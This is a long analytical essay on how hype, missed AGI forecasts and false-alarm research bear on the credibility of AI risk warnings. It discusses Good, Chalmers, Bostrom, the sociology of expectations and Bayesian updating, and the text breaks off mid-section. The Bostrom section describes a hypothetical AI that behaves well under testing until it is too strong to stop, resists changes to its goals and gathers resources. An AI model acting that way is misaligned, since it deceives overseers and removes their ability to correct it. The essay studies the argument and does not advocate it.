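# How cycles of promise and disappointment shaped the credibility of AI risk arguments

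## AI risk arguments and the predictions they arrived with

The AI risk argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, includes a 1951 version by the mathematician Alan Turing. He wrote that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He gave no dates in the passage.

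Between 2000 and 2015, many more people heard the argument about AI risk, often alongside confident predictions. Some of the best-known writers who warned about advanced AI also named the years in which they expected it, and several raised the hope that it would end disease or poverty. AI researchers and policymakers had heard such predictions before from promoters of gene therapy, nanotechnology and AI itself, who had promised a great deal and delivered late.

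### The argument from Good to Bostrom

The modern form of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback an "intelligence explosion", a term researchers still use. Forethought's recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software alone, through software and chip technology, and through those two plus chip production.

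Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His warning is entirely in that condition, which is easy to leave out. Chalmers (2010) quotes the passage in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument, but stops just before the condition. Bostrom (2014) includes the condition when he quotes the passage in *Superintelligence*.

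Chalmers set the reasoning out as premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. "AI" in his notation means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. Most writers now use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for roughly this: AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

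1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each line holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. "Soon after" describes an interval without fixing the year it starts. Chalmers wrote that the precise values were "not too important". He allowed decades for the intervals and centuries for AI to arrive.

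A faster variant, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, has the same structure. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work and machines take over that work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years, though physical limits would end the series early. The four years start when machines as capable as people take over the design work, and the calculation is the same whether that happens in 2030 or 2300.

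Superintelligence is not yet a catastrophe, and it was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, who did most to supply the remaining steps. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already argued for two of them, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The 2014 book combines them with two further claims:

- The first superintelligence could gain such a lead over its rivals that it could shape the future alone.
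- Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent (orthogonality).
- Almost any final goal is easier to reach for a machine that keeps itself running, protects its goals from change and gathers resources (instrumental convergence).
- People depend on resources that such a machine could put to other uses, and their own bodies consist of usable matter.

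A machine with a badly chosen goal could therefore have the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction, even without malice. Bostrom argues that testing the machine first might not reveal the problem, because a machine with dangerous goals would have good reason to behave well during the tests until it was too strong to stop. This reply defends the argument, but it also means that no record of good behaviour could fully settle whether a machine was safe.

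Critics have attacked several of these steps. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review of the book, collects three objections:

- The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could race ahead of the rest of the world. "Intelligence", on this view, is a name for many separate mental skills, and there is no one place to improve it.
- Katja Grace, a researcher, questions Bostrom's model of growth, in which intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between the funding of a technology and its later rate of progress.
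- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, suggested that machines might meet a wall of complexity that human minds may face too.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is much more hostile, and sees no reason why software built for a set goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This does not answer Bostrom's argument, in which control over the world is a means to some other goal. All four objections concern mechanisms, so their strength does not depend on when AGI arrives.

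### People, organisations and the word "singularity"

Many of those who brought the argument to the public worked outside university AI departments. Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, helped spread the word "singularity" for a predicted point after which machine intelligence changes society too fast to foresee. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, and expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s. In a 2000 *Wired* article, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, expressed alarm at similar predictions and suggested restricting the technologies involved.

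Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and argued for research on AI with reliably benevolent goals. The institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, had acquired the Summit, and the two bodies wanted to avoid confusion. The institute's market research had also found that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". This is modest evidence that a name could deter recruits, but it does not show that the word "singularity" in particular did so.

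Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The New Yorker profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* credits him with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from "the margins of academic thought". The Future of Life Institute came last, founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and three others to reduce risks from powerful technologies. It distributed a $10 million donation from the entrepreneur Elon Musk for research on AI safety.

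These people did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". In an essay that MIRI (2007) published under its earlier name, Yudkowsky separated three schools of thought:

- *Accelerating change*, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil. Technology improves along smooth curves, so a forecaster can say with fair precision when AI will arrive.
- *The event horizon*, associated with Vinge. Nobody can predict what minds smarter than human will do, so the future beyond them is unknowable.
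- *The intelligence explosion*, associated with Good. Smarter minds build still smarter minds, and progress runs away.

In their strong forms, the three Singularity schools contradict one another. For example, a forecaster cannot extend a curve to 2099 through an event beyond which prediction is impossible. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three into "Singularity paste", and that many newspaper readers came away with none of them, only the impression of a "geek religion". Only accelerating change has calendar dates at its core, so distrusting Kurzweil's curves gave a reader no reason to dismiss Good's feedback argument. By 2014 Bostrom had dropped the word "singularity", which he wrote had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura", in favor of "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

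### Promise, forecast and warning

Writers on advanced AI made three kinds of claim, often within a few pages of one another. A promise describes a benefit, such as AI curing disease. A forecast describes what will happen and roughly when, such as AI matching human intelligence by 2029. A dated forecast gives a year or a range of years, so anyone can check it when the time comes. A warning describes a harm that may follow, such as people losing control of AI.

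A person can consistently accept any one of these three claims, about AI's benefits, its arrival date and its dangers, while rejecting the other two. Suppose that three colleagues at a hospital in 2005 hear a speaker make all three. The cancer specialist accepts only the benefits, because narrow programs could find new drugs without ever matching a person. The computer engineer accepts only the date, based on trends in hardware, and expects obedient machines that do little for medicine. The safety officer doesn't believe the date or the promised cures, but still thinks that a machine smarter than its operators would be hard to control whenever it came. Chalmers took both the benefits and the dangers seriously, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

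The claims nevertheless appeared together from the start. Good opened his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, a forecast Vinge quoted in 1993 before adding his own. The Singularity Institute was more careful about dates. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) began by saying that the institute did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur.

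| Text | Promise | Forecast | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Human survival depends on the machine | More likely than not before the century ends | The machine might not be docile |
| Vinge, 1993 | Machines that grant every safe wish, if rules could bind them | Between 2005 and 2030 | Human extinction is one possibility |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Help in eradicating diseases and averting nuclear risks | No date | Extinction, as AI takes the resources people need |
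| Chalmers, 2010 | Cures for all known diseases, an end to poverty | Better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100 | An end to the human race |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Extremely good outcomes are possible | A sizeable chance of human-level AI by mid-century | Extinction is a plausible default |

The promises and warnings change little over half a century, while the forecasts become less definite. Bostrom's writing shows the same shift. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) made a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2014 he described two decades as a "sweet spot" for forecasters, because it is close enough to attract attention, far enough away for unknown breakthroughs to happen, and perhaps about as long as the forecaster's remaining career. But the dates Kurzweil gave in 2005 were as definite as any before them.

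The argument for AI risk does not depend on a date, but writers still had a reason to discuss timing. If superintelligence were certain to be a thousand years away, hardly anyone would have cause to work on it now. The case for early research therefore needs one loose claim about timing, that learning to control such machines might take longer than learning to build them. Brundage defended research on those terms, arguing that the problem was hard enough to justify starting even if advanced AI was decades or more away. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that they could not be very confident that AI would arrive within the next few decades, and asked only that safety plans allow for the possibility. A dated prediction such as "by 2029" is a far stronger claim than either of these, and far easier to remember.

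### The two audiences

How AI researchers and policymakers respond to AI risk arguments depends largely on credibility, an audience's readiness to act on a claim it cannot check for itself. Researchers can judge claims about existing programs, but until recently they had no machines on which to test claims about AI more capable than people. Policymakers can check even less and rely heavily on what researchers tell them, so researchers' doubts can spread to government.

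Among researchers, taking the risk seriously would mean spending careers and grant money on it, publishing on it in the field's ordinary journals and conferences, and saying in public that it deserves attention. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues called for computer scientists to study programs that can rewrite themselves without changing their goals, and for other researchers to model how quickly AI might improve and how countries might avoid an arms race. Among policymakers, the signs would be public money for such research, official reports that mention the risk, staff who can examine AI systems, and laws that bind the companies building them. A law or a research programme commits people for years, but a minister can mention a danger in a speech and do nothing further.

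Bostrom calls the opposite attitude the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. Chalmers had already noticed in 2010 that academics mostly ignored the intelligence explosion, and he tentatively suggested that its "highly speculative flavor" had put them off. Futurist rhetoric, meaning confident public prediction of radical technological change, may have made researchers and officials slower to examine a warning that did not depend on it. They may equally have had other reasons to wait, such as gaps in the argument or the weakness of the AI systems of the time. How far Chalmers was right also matters for understanding the years from 2022 to 2026, when dated forecasts returned and some of the loudest warnings came from companies that sell AI.

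## How promises about technology win support and lead to disappointment

Chalmers suspected that academics ignored the intelligence explosion partly because it sounded speculative. Whether that is likely depends on how audiences usually treat bold claims about a technology's future. Sociologists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly in medicine, energy and electronics. Their field, the sociology of expectations, examines how such claims affect funding, careers and policy in the present, rather than whether they will come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this approach as a change from looking into the future to looking at it.

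### From promise to requirement

A new technology has no customers or track record, so developers seeking money can only describe what it will do. They may also need regulators to permit trials and patients to volunteer for them, and they compete with other developers for this support. Brown (2003) concludes in *Hope Against Hype* that early promises are almost bound to be exaggerated, because modest ones would attract too few investors and allies.

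Once other people accept a promise, it begins to bind those who made it. Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher, named this process the promise–requirement cycle, and *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) summarises it. The promise starts as a vague picture of a possible world. People who take it up work out which functions the technology would need, and those functions become requirements. The requirements justify a "protected space", a funded project with some time to work before anyone demands a finished product. Results lead to a revised promise and another round. Over several rounds the gap between the promise and the actual work may shrink, but it does not always.

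Suppose a chemist promises a membrane that will make seawater drinkable at low cost. An interested water company specifies the flow rate and price it would need, and a ministry funds a laboratory to achieve them. The chemist now has targets to meet, and both organisations will ask about progress.

In *Promising technology*, van Lente (1993) argues that promises turned into requirements in three cases of increasing scale. In a research project at the chemical company Akzo, expectations set the research agenda and protected the project. In membrane technology, a community of researchers and firms grew around something that did not yet exist. The largest case, the worldwide race for high-definition television, drew on a general belief in technological progress. The cases show that this can happen, but three are too few to establish how common it is. In 1998 van Lente and Arie Rip called such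 a promise a "forceful fiction", a story that is not yet true but that people act on.

A promise gains strength when many people share it. Kornelia Konrad argued in 2006 that collective expectations become social facts that people take for granted, as Shi and Herniman (2023) recount in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*. A manager who privately doubts a technology may still invest in it because competitors and customers behave as if it were coming.

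When a company makes promises about a technology, its rivals respond with promises of their own. Around 2000, the carmaker Daimler made strong statements about selling hydrogen cars by 2004, and Honda, Toyota and General Motors followed. Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that the excitement set off two races, one to develop the technology and one to raise expectations of it. They also argue that such hype can be useful because it can end a waiting game in which each firm holds back until another moves.

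How much researchers and newspapers exaggerate also depends on who pays for the science. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes the sociologist Ulrike Felt's comparison of how newspapers in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. IBM's laboratory in Zurich made an important discovery in 1986, yet Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers kept largely to technical details, while American newspapers wrote about technological dreams and competition with Japan. The discovery's scientific importance cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in all four countries. Felt pointed out that physicists in the field were short of money and could use press coverage to bargain for funding, and that American universities in particular felt they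 needed public support.

### Late results and sudden collapse

Brown and Michael studied the example of transplants from animals to people to see what happened when results did not arrive. In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer revived this old idea. Researchers hoped to give pig organs human genetic markers so that a patient's immune system would accept them. A leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Attention centred on hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ. A government regulator recalled the belief that once this was overcome, the rest would be "plain sailing". Researchers then found further immune barriers.

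Brown reports van Lente's explanation of why confidence in a technology often collapses suddenly instead of declining gradually as bad news comes in. As problems mount, supporters become nervous, and advocates have to promise more to keep them. Eventually the effort becomes too great, confidence collapses, and people look for someone to blame. Brown sees this pattern in the British transplant work, where the talk of limitless organs continued while the animal experiments gave disappointing results. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as leaked reports described the concealment of negative findings.

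Borup and Konrad call this rise and fall the hype–disappointment cycle. They add that expectations may grow again afterwards, with the same content or a new version. According to Shi and Herniman's summary, Konrad's list of triggers for a fall includes disappointing project results, but also developments outside the technology itself, such as rising hopes for a competing technology and movements in financial markets.

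Failed promises often hurt other people more than those who made them. Brown describes Icelanders who put their savings into deCODE, a genetics company with access to the nation's medical and genetic records, and saw the shares fall to less than a tenth of their original value. Researchers can suffer too. *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, a conference version of Bakker and Budde's study, reports that after about ten years of hype, the hydrogen community found private research money hard to raise, and its members blamed their own earlier overpromising. They may have been right, but electric cars had become the new favourite by then and would probably have drawn money away from hydrogen anyway.

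Disappointment with one technology does not always make people suspicious of the next. Brown and Michael asked their interviewees whether stem cells, then the newest hope in medicine, would disappoint as animal organ transplants had. A kidney surgeon who had shared the earlier enthusiasm expected fewer obstacles with stem cells, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do". A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh predicted the same "brick walls" and attributed the optimism to the need to raise money. In general, people close to laboratory research applied the lessons of one technology to others, while those further away, especially potential users, tended to treat each technology as a separate case.

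The sample was small, and the interviewees were recalling events whose outcome they knew. But if the pattern holds more widely, AI researchers would be more likely than most people to remember old claims about thinking machines when they hear a new one.

### Why some fields survive disappointment

A fall in expectations can have very different consequences for different technologies. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, chosen because both the technologies and their markets differ. The patterns of hype varied a great deal. A field's ability to cope with disappointment depended partly on how expectations for single projects, for the whole field and for the technology's place in society interacted. An investor could lose faith in one internet telephone company, for instance,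 and still expect most calls to move to the internet.

Expectations for stationary fuel cells, which supply electricity and heat to buildings, peaked in 2001 and then fell sharply, but development work continued largely as before. People had lowered their hopes for fuel cells in general without giving up the wider ideas that made the technology seem worthwhile. New organisations and rules had also begun to form around the technology, and these made each participant's work more useful to the others.

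Bakker and Budde similarly concluded that disappointment over hydrogen did the most damage where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. This suggests that a field should secure permanent posts and lasting programmes while it is popular. But the most promising work may also win long-term support most easily, so its promise could be part of the reason it suffers less damage.

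Developers have a strong incentive to raise expectations when their technology needs new infrastructure. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015) compares hybrid cars with fuel-cell cars. A hybrid can use existing petrol stations, but a fuel-cell car needs a new network of hydrogen stations, which nobody will build unless they expect the cars to sell.

A field can also disappoint people and later win them back. *The role of overpromising in system change* examines two periods of enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy, in the 1970s and around 2000. In both, the visions suited the mood of the time and drew support from hopes for related technologies.

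Support does not always follow results. Audétat points to technologies that produced what their developers had promised but lost funding after a round or two, because investors found them unattractive or they threatened established interests. Others kept their funding and credibility without the promised breakthrough, as if the need to deliver it could be postponed indefinitely. An audience may therefore not revise its view when a result is late, even though it has a reason to.

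### Measuring hype, and the Gartner curve

Researchers cannot observe expectations directly, so they count things that should rise and fall with them. Shi and Herniman list press coverage, patents and media searches among the usual measures. Each has weaknesses. Article counts measure attention, which a scandal can raise as easily as a breakthrough, so researchers also need to record whether the coverage is hopeful or critical. Patents reflect firms' work more than public belief. Funding shows commitment, but a five-year grant keeps paying out even if confidence disappears before it ends.

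A more direct method is to collect the claims themselves. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements of expectation about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008. They found signs of hype in all three fuel technologies they examined. Their method separates hopeful statements from doubtful ones, which a count of articles cannot do, but it captures only what people were willing to say in public.

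The best-known picture of hype is the "hype cycle", which the American consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. The curve climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises along a gentler "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner serves more than 10,000 companies, and many managers use the curve to decide when to invest.

The hype cycle is weak evidence that every technology follows the same path. Shi and Herniman note that its vertical axis sometimes stands for expectations and sometimes for visibility. The two can move in opposite directions, as when a fatal accident makes a technology more visible but lowers expectations for it. Most academic studies have also set out to confirm that hype exists, using various measures of visibility, and have done little to explain it. Researchers who start with technologies famous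 for their hype will find it more often than they would among technologies in general.

Brown and Michael identify a circular argument in this kind of model. People take high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, and then explain the high hopes by its youth. The curve also always ends in recovery, so if a technology stays unpopular for thirty years, a believer can say that it is still in the trough. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, object that the curve is too linear, because a technology changes as people develop and use it. It may be a different product by the time it leaves the trough.

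Audétat adds that Gartner takes part in the market it describes. If enough investors wait for the slope before buying, they help produce the pattern the curve shows. The three cases that van Lente and colleagues studied are a more reliable guide, and they had no common shape. Hype followed by disappointment is common, but nobody can tell from the curve whether a field that has fallen out of favour will recover.

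### The certainty trough

How readily people believe a promise also depends on how close they are to the work. Brown and Michael explain this with the certainty trough, an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Uncertainty is high among the people who do the experiments, because they know how much can go wrong. It is low among those who use or support the work without doing it, such as investors and officials. It is high again among outsiders who oppose the technology or work on a rival. The trough is the dip that the users and supporters form in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research.

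The transplant interviews fit this pattern fairly well. Scientists close to the experiments knew about the unsolved problems, and animal welfare campaigners had moral reasons to question the whole project. People between these two groups had heard that the organs were coming and had little means of checking. Brown traces part of their confidence to press releases, in which laboratories leave out most of the qualifications they put in their scientific papers.

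Scientists do not always behave as the graph suggests, and can sound as certain as any investor when they need money. Brown and Michael explain this by arguing that one person may be both a doubting researcher and an entrepreneur with something to sell. Doubt and promotion can also appear in a single document. Brown quotes a January 2000 press release from PE Corporation, the American company that owned the genetics firm Celera. Below the main announcement, a legal notice listed reasons its predictions might fail, including the lack of any precedent for Celera's business plan.

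The graph also shows only one point in time. For animal transplants, the trough narrowed over the 1990s as users and supporters learned about the problems and fewer people remained certain.

In debates about AI, the certainty trough would contain futurists and their keenest readers, who should be more certain that superintelligence is coming than people who write AI programs. Kurzweil's confident dates fit that prediction. But it is hard to say who is close to a machine that nobody has built, and in 2005 AI researchers were close only to far weaker programs. The trough also cannot show which group is right. Researchers may have doubts because they know of real obstacles, or because they are used to methods that will soon be replaced. Someone who is uncertain whether AGI will arrive by 2029 should be as unwilling to rule it out as to predict it.

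### Warnings as expectations

Most of this research concerns hopeful claims. Borup and colleagues describe expectations as "wishful enactments of a desired future", which hardly fits a prediction of human extinction. Borup and Konrad count threats and risks as "negative" expectations, though they judged in 2004 that hopeful ones were more common in most fields. Brown argues that hope and fear strengthen each other, because a technology powerful enough to transform medicine also sounds powerful enough to do great harm. So people who stop believing in the technology's power may dismiss both the promise and the warning, as happened with nanotechnology.

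Audétat goes further and argues that frightening stories can win the competition for attention. The main example is a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who examined 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Within months a headline announced that "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034", which turned an estimate of risk in one country into a forecast for all jobs by a specific year. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published experts' predictions that new jobs would balance the losses, and the press hardly noticed. Audétat thinks this was probably because the report had no striking figure.

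In Audétat's account, people turned to pessimistic stories because the optimistic ones of the 1990s had become too optimistic to believe. This is plausible, but the article follows one episode and does not compare the coverage of many promises and warnings. It shows that a warning can spread faster than a reassurance, but not that warnings usually do. Audétat also places artificial general intelligence among the stories "disconnected from computer science", but how a story spreads, or how popular it becomes, is not evidence of whether such machines are possible.

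People who warn about a technology need money and allies, as people who make promises about it do. An institute that accepts a grant to make AI safer has made a promise, and its donors can reasonably ask for results. Giving a warning creates a different kind of obligation, because the person giving it is asking others to act, such as governments or the companies building AI. If they do nothing, that person has not broken a promise.

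The analogy fails more seriously when someone checks the prediction. A promise of a cure fails if no cure arrives, but a warning can succeed by preventing what it predicts. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under heavy lorries, the council bans them, and the bridge is still standing twenty years later. Its survival does not show whether the engineer saved it or underestimated its strength. Inspectors could look for cracks, or find similar bridges where lorries kept crossing. Without such evidence, anyone whose prediction of disaster failed could claim that the warning had worked. People who give warnings can reduce this problem by stating in advance what they expect to happen if nobody acts.

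A warning can also encourage what it describes. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. According to Audétat, the physicist Leo Szilard read the novel after leaving Germany, and it encouraged him to continue his work and to argue for building such a bomb before the Nazis could.

Lost credibility should also affect promises and warnings differently. An investor might consider spending £1 million on a project with a 50% chance of returning £3 million. The expected return is £1.5 million, so the project looks worthwhile. If the investor halves the probability because the developers have exaggerated before, the expected return falls to £750,000, which is less than the project costs. A town might consider spending £1 million on a barrier against a flood that has a 10% chance of happening and would cost £100 million. Halving that probability reduces the expected loss from £10 million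 to £5 million, so the barrier, if it works, is still worth building.

An audience could therefore distrust the people who give a warning and still have good reason to act on it. Sceptics dislike warnings about enormous harms because of the same arithmetic. If the predicted loss is large enough, almost any probability seems to justify precautions, however often the same people have been wrong. A sceptic can fairly ask for evidence on how the harm would happen and whether the proposed precaution would prevent it.

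## How a missed forecast changes trust in a warning

When a forecaster's date passes and nothing has happened, listeners learn something about the forecaster. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to work out how much this should change their view of the forecaster's next warning. The rule compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false.

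### An invented example

Suppose a ministry takes advice from 200 technology forecasters. Half are reliable, and 70% of their forecasts come true. The other half are unreliable, and 20% of theirs do. The officials cannot tell the two groups apart, so they give each forecaster a 50% chance of being reliable.

Each forecaster names a year by which some new machine will exist, and each picks a different machine. On average, 30 of the 100 reliable forecasters miss, and so do 80 of the 100 unreliable ones. If an official knows only that a certain forecaster missed, the probability that the forecaster is reliable falls to 30/110, or 0.27. If those 110 people forecast again, on average 9 of the 30 reliable ones and 64 of the 80 unreliable ones miss a second time. The probability that a forecaster who missed twice is reliable is therefore 9/73, or 0.12.

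Bayes' rule puts the first of these steps into symbols, where the upright bar means "given":

P(reliable | miss) = P(miss | reliable) × P(reliable) ÷ P(miss) = 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.27

The 0.55 is the share of all forecasts that miss, 110 out of 200. Successes also change trust, so officials who remember only the misses will trust every forecaster too little. Trust in a forecaster whose first prediction comes true rises from 0.5 to 0.78, and a success after one miss brings it back up to 0.57.

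A forecaster with no record warns of a hazard that officials had thought 5% likely. Reliable forecasters warn in 90% of cases where the hazard is real and in 10% of cases where it is not. Unreliable ones warn half the time, whether or not it is real. This forecaster is equally likely to be either kind, so the chance of a warning is 70% if the hazard is real (midway between 90% and 50%) and 30% if it is not (midway between 10% and 50%). In 1,000 such cases, the 50 with a real hazard would produce 35 warnings and the 950 without one would produce 285. Since 35 of the 320 warnings would be correct, the warning raises the probability of the hazard from 5% to 10.9%.

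| Misses before the warning | Probability that the forecaster is reliable | Chance of a warning if the hazard is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Estimate of the hazard after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 70% | 30% | 10.9% |
| One | 0.27 | 61% | 39% | 7.6% |
| Two | 0.12 | 55% | 45% | 6.0% |

More misses would bring the last figure closer to 5%, but never below it. In this model, a warning from a thoroughly discredited forecaster is no more informative than a coin toss, so it leaves the officials with the 5% estimate they had before the forecaster spoke. A forecaster's being wrong about the date is therefore not enough reason to conclude that the danger is imaginary.

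The estimate could fall below 5% under other assumptions. If unreliable forecasters were more likely to warn about an imaginary hazard than a real one, their warning would be evidence against the hazard. The estimate could also fall if the 5% starting figure came from the same forecaster. Officials who believed that figure only because they had heard the forecaster speak the year before should lower it when they stop trusting the forecaster.

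As with the flood barrier, the lost credibility changes the decision only if the precaution is expensive enough. If removing the hazard costs 8% of the possible loss, the officials should pay if the forecaster has no misses, but not after one miss. If it costs 1%, they should pay in every row of the table.

### Dates, hazards and other people's mistakes

The example treats reliability as a single trait, but a person may be poor at predicting when a technology will arrive and good at seeing what could go wrong with it. To name the year a machine will arrive, a forecaster has to guess at funding, the price of computer chips and unforeseen obstacles. The forecaster needs none of this to notice that a machine with a badly chosen goal might resist correction. If the two skills are unrelated, two missed dates leave the estimate in the example at 10.9%. If the officials think the skills are equally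 likely to be unrelated or to always go together, the estimate falls to 8.1% after two misses.

Forecasting well and giving sound warnings probably take overlapping skills. Someone who ignores contrary evidence, or who enjoys attention more than accuracy, is likely to do badly at both. So the reason a forecast failed matters. Overestimating next year's research budget is a more forgivable mistake than brushing aside every objection.

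A missed date is also evidence about the technology. If several predicted years for human-level AI pass without it, building it may be harder than the forecasters thought, and any danger from it may be further away. That is a reason to revise the timetable for preparing.

Some forecasts that are counted as wrong were nearly right. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if the tornado strikes outside the warned area or after the warning has expired. By this count, 76% of the country's tornado warnings in 2003 were false. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on how to score warnings, argues that such figures misrepresent both the number of real false alarms and the skill of the forecasters. A prediction of human-level AI by 2029 would likewise be wrong if it arrived in 2032, but a government that had prepared for it would still have found the prediction useful.

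Audiences may also blame a whole group for one person's misses. Suppose a forecaster who has never named a date gives the ministry the same warning. If the officials count someone else's two misses against this forecaster, they will arrive at 6.0% when they should have reached 10.9%. Large groups are especially vulnerable to this. If 20 reliable forecasters each make one prediction, about six will miss, and a critic can cite those failures while ignoring the successes.

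A missed forecast is a reason to doubt other forecasts made with the same method. If ten forecasters extend the same curve of computing power, the failure of one counts against the other nine. It is only weak evidence against Good's argument, which doesn't use such a curve.

### How people respond to false alarms

Tornado warnings are a good place to look for this loss of trust, because they are frequent and often wrong. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates, controlling for other influences on casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

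Residents may have stopped taking shelter, which would explain the extra deaths, but casualty records do not show how people responded to warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) is based on telephone interviews with 804 people, conducted within weeks of 17 storms or warnings. Where a county's false-alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet residents had little idea of the rate. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas. Only 11% of the households in the sample gave an interview, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

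They also asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning with no good cause, and some of this second group spoke of being lied to. People can therefore disagree about whether the same missed forecast was bad luck or dishonesty.

A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 adults in twelve southeastern states. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. The true rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action after a warning. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning,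 and 38% said that they would second-guess it.

What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did. False-alarm rates were also so high almost everywhere in the Southeast that the survey may have had too little variation to detect an effect. Even so, Trainor and colleagues had already noted that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes did not find that people responded less after false alarms. People may even be too tolerant of them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee asked participants how much they would pay for warning signals of varying accuracy. When the hazard was unlikely, participants did not reduce their offers enough to cover the cost of extra false alarms.

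False alarms sometimes weaken the response to a warning, but not always, and few people keep the sort of tally that Bayes' rule requires. People also have more reason to forgive false alarms about tornadoes than about AI. Everyone knows that tornadoes exist, and one tornado warning in four is followed by a tornado, a far greater risk than on an ordinary afternoon. Nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people.

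### Stating the odds

A good warning system will often be wrong. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid that followed this rule gave the best available advice, but most of its recommendations to salt looked mistaken the next morning, because the temperature had stayed above freezing on 29 of those 45 nights (64%).

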